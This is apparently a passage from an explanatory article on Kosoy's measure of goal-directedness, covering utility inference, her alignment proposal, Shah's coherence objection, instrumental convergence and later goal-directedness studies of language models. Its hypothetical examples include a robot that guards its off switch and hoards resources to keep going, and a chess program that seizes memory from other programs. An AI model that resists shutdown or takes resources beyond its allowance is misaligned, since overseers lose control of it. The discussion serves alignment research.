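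Kosoy partly answers this by observing that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational and often change it when they learn about it. A policy covers every possible history, including those in which someone points out the smoker's mistake, so the smoker's reactions are part of the evidence. She also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned only makes sense in a model where people have more or less well-defined values. She compares this with the sun's center of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

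### Is the inferred goal unique?

Even without contrived goals, several sensible goals may fit a policy equally well. When Kosoy first proposed the score, she conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and goals. Specifically, she conjectured that if a policy has a very high score for one combination of goal and beliefs, and an equally high score for another, then any policy that is optimal under the second combination must be nearly optimal under the first.

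One commenter objected that this wouldn't recover the utility function, since different utility functions can share an optimal policy. Kosoy answered that recovering it wasn't necessarily the aim. An AI could watch someone who does as well as limited computing power allows, then use more of it to serve the same unknown goal better. In the same reply, she said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

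The 2023 post makes a new attempt to identify a policy's goal, starting with the case in which the observer already knows the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same choices. For example, halving the probability of a world and doubling everything at stake in it leaves every choice unchanged. With the beliefs fixed, the candidate goals are the utility functions that give the policy the highest score, or nearly the highest. Kosoy doesn't expect a stable answer for every policy, since "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". She hopes for one when the score is very high, and concentrates on policies whose score is infinite.

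Her new conjecture is that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions are locally equivalent. This means that for any complete history, among all histories that share a long enough beginning with it, one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaling of Celsius. The multiplier and constant may differ from one group of histories to another.

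In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R asked whether the requirement was too strict, because squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 doesn't change which outcome is best. Kosoy said no, because squaring changes expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 beats an even chance of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. After squaring, the guaranteed option is worth 0.36 and the gamble still averages 0.5, so the gamble is better.

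Frank_R also asked about changes to the utility of situations the optimal policy never reaches, such as a slightly lower value for a strange position in Go. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If an action is never chosen by the policy, setting to 0 the utility of everything that follows it leaves the policy optimal, because the change only makes the alternatives worse. But if the original function varies in that region, the new one is not a positive rescaling of it, because the new one is constant there.

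Kosoy suggested four repairs:

- let utility depend only on observations and not on actions;
- use only rewards that depend on what the agent can expect to follow from its possible future actions;
- compare the two functions only along histories that the policy can produce;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

Kosoy noted that comparing only the histories the policy produces might be too weak for her purposes. An AI that acts for someone will reach situations the person would never have entered, and the comparison doesn't determine the person's goals in those situations. She also didn't know how to extend the requirement that a policy be optimal everywhere to agents with finite scores.

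Another commenter then found a counterexample to the repair that uses only observations. In terms of the lamp, let k be the number of times it lights before first staying dark. One utility function is 1 − 2^−k and the other is 1 − 3^−k, and both equal 1 if the lamp lights forever. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 3/4 to a world in which left always lights the lamp and right never does. Always pressing left is then optimal for both functions. But the functions fall short of 1 by 2^−k and 3^−k, and the ratio of these gaps grows with k, so no single rescaling can relate the two functions near the history in which the lamp lights forever.

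"Always press left" is a simple policy with a score near zero, so this example doesn't settle the case Kosoy cares about most. The commenter suspected that the same problem arises for policies with infinite scores, but found it hard to construct an example. The conjecture remains open for those policies.

### The score in Kosoy's alignment proposal

Kosoy wants to use the measure in Physicalist Superimitation, an informal proposal, formerly called PreDCA, for an AI that pursues its user's goals better than the user can. The AI would consider many hypotheses about the universe. For each, it would work out which computations the universe is running and use ADAM to decide which of them are agents. It would identify the user as the agent that it affects, and is affected by, especially directly. It would then infer the user's utility function and choose the policy that does best on average across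 the hypotheses. Kosoy warns that the threshold for counting as an agent needs care, because another creature in the room could otherwise be mixed up with the user.

The proposal requires the AI to infer people's goals accurately, but people have finite scores. Kosoy expects the inference to become nearly perfect only as the score goes to infinity, and a user with an infinite score already acts optimally, so the AI couldn't help them do better. For an ordinary user, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. Kosoy's most promising remedy is to give the AI more computing power than the user has, so that its advantage might outweigh those errors.

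## Does the measure answer Shah's objection?

Kosoy's score shows that "goal-directed" can be defined in a way that excludes some behavior. It doesn't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed in that sense, and Shah's post was mainly about the arguments for that prediction.

Kosoy's definition correctly distinguishes a robot that twitches at random from one that is trying to keep twitching. One commenter on Shah's post pointed out that the second kind could be a threat, because it might gather resources to avoid breaking down. Shah agreed, but said that a random number generator hooked up to motors isn't trying to keep itself twitching. Both robots maximize some utility function, so saying that a robot maximizes expected utility doesn't distinguish them.

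The score can distinguish a robot that works to keep twitching from one that only twitches. Suppose the first robot repairs its motors, hoards batteries and guards its off switch, and the simplest policy that would keep it twitching as long has a complexity of 5,000. If the goal of twitching for as long as possible and the necessary beliefs together have a complexity of 1,000, this robot scores at least 4,000. The robot that only twitches scores about zero.

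Shah could accept all this. In a later exchange, he granted that expected utility maximization is not vacuous for an observer who also knows what the agent would have done in other circumstances. He still thought that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions to consider. Kosoy's preference for simple utility functions is such an assumption.

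### From a definition to a prediction

A commenter in another discussion of coherence conceded that utility theory rules out no policy, but argued that someone who assumes simple goals and beliefs will expect very different behavior from someone who assumes simple policies. The commenter's empirical claim, which Kosoy's score would also need, is that highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways that can be explained by simple utility functions and not merely by simple policies, which means they will tend to have high scores.

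The commenter also asked what the argument for this claim is, and doubted that it was the usual coherence arguments, though perhaps someone could build simplicity into them. As evidence for the claim, the commenter noted that if habits and norms were enough to predict what others do, we probably wouldn't explain each other's behavior by goals and beliefs as well. But the commenter also thought that simple policies often describe realistic agents better. Someone who never lies, for example, is following a rule about actions.

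Physical limits rule out enormous tables of actions, which score near zero on Kosoy's measure, but they leave many small policies that also score near zero. A coauthor of the reward modeling paper that Shah had cited argued that nobody could build a truly arbitrary policy, because its table of actions would be larger than the universe. A policy with an unrelated response to every sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would need about 10^90 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Shah answered that people could still build the randomly twitching robot. He agreed with the broader point to the extent that it was an argument about economic efficiency, which he treated separately.

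Grace argues that coherence arguments still give reason to expect a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, which AI Impacts describes as acting on systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. An agent with weak, inconsistent goals has a reason to reform itself. In a reply to Grace, Richard Ngo objected that this argument requires inferring the agent's preferences from its behavior, which exposes it to Shah's criticism again. Kosoy's score partly answers Ngo, because it infers goals from behavior without accepting contrived ones. However, the definition doesn't imply that an agent's score will rise as it revises itself.

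### Training as the missing premise

In a recent comment, Yudkowsky objected that Shah's post misses how the coherence argument works in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning environment bases reward on later outcomes, so an agent that pays to trade in circles will get less reward. Evolution similarly selects against such behavior in organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. An agent could in theory prefer histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky thinks training would eliminate such preferences.

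One commenter divided the argument into two parts. First, something has to make the agent care about outcomes. Second, a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. On this reading, Shah's point is only that nobody may skip the first part. The commenter said that training on outcomes is a valid way to supply it, and that developers already train AI this way. The commenter strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knows of no airtight theorem showing that they will, and thinks this gap matters for alignment.

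To show that the argument depends on the premise, the commenter imagined a play stock market in a classroom. The students don't care how much fake money they end up with but love making prices hit funny numbers, so nobody takes the many easy profits. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to coherent traders. That is true of markets, but it again relies on selection, because a market removes traders who lose money, much as training removes policies that get low grades.

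Shah himself told Kosoy that deep reinforcement learning was likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", to produce strongly goal-directed systems.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument follows almost directly from Kosoy's definition. Suppose training produces a policy that does well on a hard task with a simple test. An observer can ascribe to it the goal of passing the test and beliefs that match the training environment. If the goal and beliefs are simple and no simple policy does as well, the policy's goal-directedness score is high by definition. So anyone who expects training to produce such policies should expect high scores.

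But we can infer little from this high score about how the system would behave in situations unlike training. If the ascribed beliefs give a situation a one-in-a-billion chance, the policy's behavior there hardly affects its expected utility. A system could behave very differently in that situation and still have about the same score. Many worries about advanced AI concern such situations.

### Does a high score mean danger?

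A policy can also score high while doing something harmless, because Kosoy's utility functions can depend on the agent's own actions. The puzzle solver from earlier could print the 500 bits on paper and stop, with no machine to check its answer. If its goal is to print a solution, it needs no special beliefs about the world, so its score rises from 350 to about 500 − 100 = 400. Money or power would be useless to it, because the printout fully achieves its goal. This is an inference from the definition, not a result that Kosoy states.

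The usual argument that capable agents seek power is called instrumental convergence. In Nick Bostrom's version, things such as resources help an agent succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This argument allows for exceptions. As one commenter on Shah's post understood it, a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes that extra resources would let the agent reach strictly higher utility. The printing device doesn't meet that condition.

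Alex Turner's theorems are about most reward functions. They show that if a reward function is chosen at random, a farsighted agent's best policy tends to keep more final states within reach. Turner accepts that twitching is optimal for some reward functions, and that a critic could say people don't choose reward functions at random. He doesn't think this matters much, because the theorems still reveal the underlying pressures.

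Kosoy and Shah disagreed about whether planning itself is dangerous. Shah argued that an AI could be very good at finding plans without pursuing resources or survival, for instance if it found plans that people could carry out to get what they wanted. He gave Google Maps as an example of a planner with no such aims.

Kosoy replied that Google Maps is irrelevant because it works only within a model that people gave it. She was talking about generally intelligent agents, which start out knowing little and build sophisticated models of the world. She argued that any sufficiently sophisticated model implies that resources and the like are worth having. She suspected that even a superhuman AI for mathematics would have to build models of "mathematical behaviors".

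Kosoy also doubted that leaving the execution to people would help much. People who blindly follow a plan they can't understand are effectively an extension of the AI, while people who can understand it might as well review it and let the AI carry it out. Shah thought it plausible that an AI would need to act on its own plans, but not necessary. Kosoy expected systems that learn to plan by imitating people to be too inefficient to compete with AI that plans on its own.

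Kosoy's argument assumes general intelligence, which her score doesn't measure. A high score requires only one goal. Even with a perfect model of the world, the printing device would have no reason to seek power, since power can't improve its result. Kosoy may be right about agents with open-ended goals in the physical world, but the score alone doesn't identify them.

### Where does the agent end?

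In the same comments, one commenter noted that superhuman chess programs have never tried to shut down other programs on the computer to get more memory. Another described how a program that learns while searching could come to do this without knowing that other programs exist. If a very wide search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system may close other programs, which frees memory for the chess program. The chess program can then search further and evaluate positions better, so training reinforces the wide search.

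If a policy is a rule that maps chess positions to moves, nothing in this program's policy affects other programs, and an observer would see only good chess. If requests for memory also count as actions, the same program's policy includes taking memory from other programs. Someone must specify the actions and observations before applying Kosoy's definition, and the score depends on that choice.

The choice of what counts as part of the agent can remove a high score entirely. Suppose a person solves the 500-bit puzzle by copying the answer from a notebook. If the notebook is part of the environment, "type the answer written in the notebook" is a very short policy and scores about zero. If the person and the notebook together count as the agent, that agent types 500 bits it didn't observe anywhere and scores about 350.

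### Other ways to exclude contrived goals

In the 2019 reply to Shah's post, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected utility maximizer. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and then looks up a contrived utility function, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this definition.

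Shah thought this explained our concept of goal-directedness, but that as an argument about risk it would also class harmless things as dangerous. Some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by treating them as having goals, yet these relatives shouldn't fear that their laptops will take over. The author replied that the definition is also meant to cover mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that danger increases with the power of the optimizer that the best model describes. Shah also welcomed the post for basing the worry on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, as he had wanted people to do.

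Orseau and colleagues estimate the probability that a system is an agent by comparing a weighted mixture of goals with a weighted mixture of devices that just map observations to actions. A contrived utility function gets little weight because its description is long. In the puzzle, if each extra bit halves the weight, a 100-bit checker gets about 2^400 times the weight of a 500-bit list of keystrokes. A random table gets no such advantage here or from Kosoy's score.

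*Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead excludes contrived goals by restricting what utility can depend on. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function and finds the most random policy for each achievable level of expected utility. It then takes whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actions:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here p(action) is the probability that the predicting policy gives to the agent's action, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all decisions. For example, suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69.

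If utility could depend on the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. The observer therefore has to define utility over other variables, such as the mouse's location. The paper warns that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little.

MEG and Kosoy's score can differ sharply. A robot that always moves left along a corridor gets the highest possible MEG for the goal of being as far left as possible, but Kosoy's score is near zero because the policy is so simple.

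One experiment used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the optimal policy's MEG each time. MEG for the true reward fell as the goal became easier, because more policies could reach it by luck. When the researchers instead used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behavior, MEG stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explained its behavior better than the true one. Kosoy's score could have the same problem, since it also uses whichever goal makes the policy look best.

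*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure meant to be easier to compute. Kosoy's definition requires a maximum over all utility functions and universal Turing machines, and Orseau and colleagues had tested theirs only in small grid worlds. Xu and Rivera compare the probability of getting a policy by picking one at random with the probability of getting it by picking a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities. Every policy is still optimal for some contrived reward function, but one function among so many barely changes the ratio.

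A classifier trained to tell optimal policies from random ones in 10,000 small artificial worlds provided an estimate of the ratio. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach directly. Optimal policies tended to keep moving and keep their options open, which fits Turner's results on power.

The method was much less informative in worlds with less structure. When Xu and Rivera solved such a world for 10,000 random reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. Nearly every policy seemed about as likely to be optimal as any other, so being optimal for some reward was again almost no evidence of a goal.

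They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B in two ways, using feedback on either a single random token (a word or piece of a word) or every token. A classifier could identify which feedback the models had received from their internal activity, even on a different set of math problems. The training therefore left a detectable trace, but that doesn't show that the models with sparse feedback had goals.

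### Measurements in language models

Researchers can't feasibly calculate Kosoy's score for a language model, because they would have to find the simplest policy that does as well. They have measured narrower properties instead. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model uses the capabilities it has when a larger task requires several of them. For example, a model that can add prices and compare shops, but guesses when someone asks for the cheapest basket of groceries, isn't fully using its capabilities. The study covered models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

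The study's measure adjusts for ability, whereas Kosoy's score increases with it. A weak model that does everything it can might look fully goal-directed in the study and still score low on Kosoy's measure, because a simple policy could match its results. A very capable model that makes half an effort could score low in the study and high on Kosoy's measure.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines an evaluation of an agent's behavior with probes of its internal representations, because the researchers regard goal-directedness as an interaction of beliefs, planning and choice of action. The agent navigated to a goal in fully visible grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. The study also includes environments with several goals, to test how agents handle instrumental goals. Probes could in principle help distinguish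 an agent that searches for a route from one that has memorized it, which Kosoy's score can't do if both behave identically.
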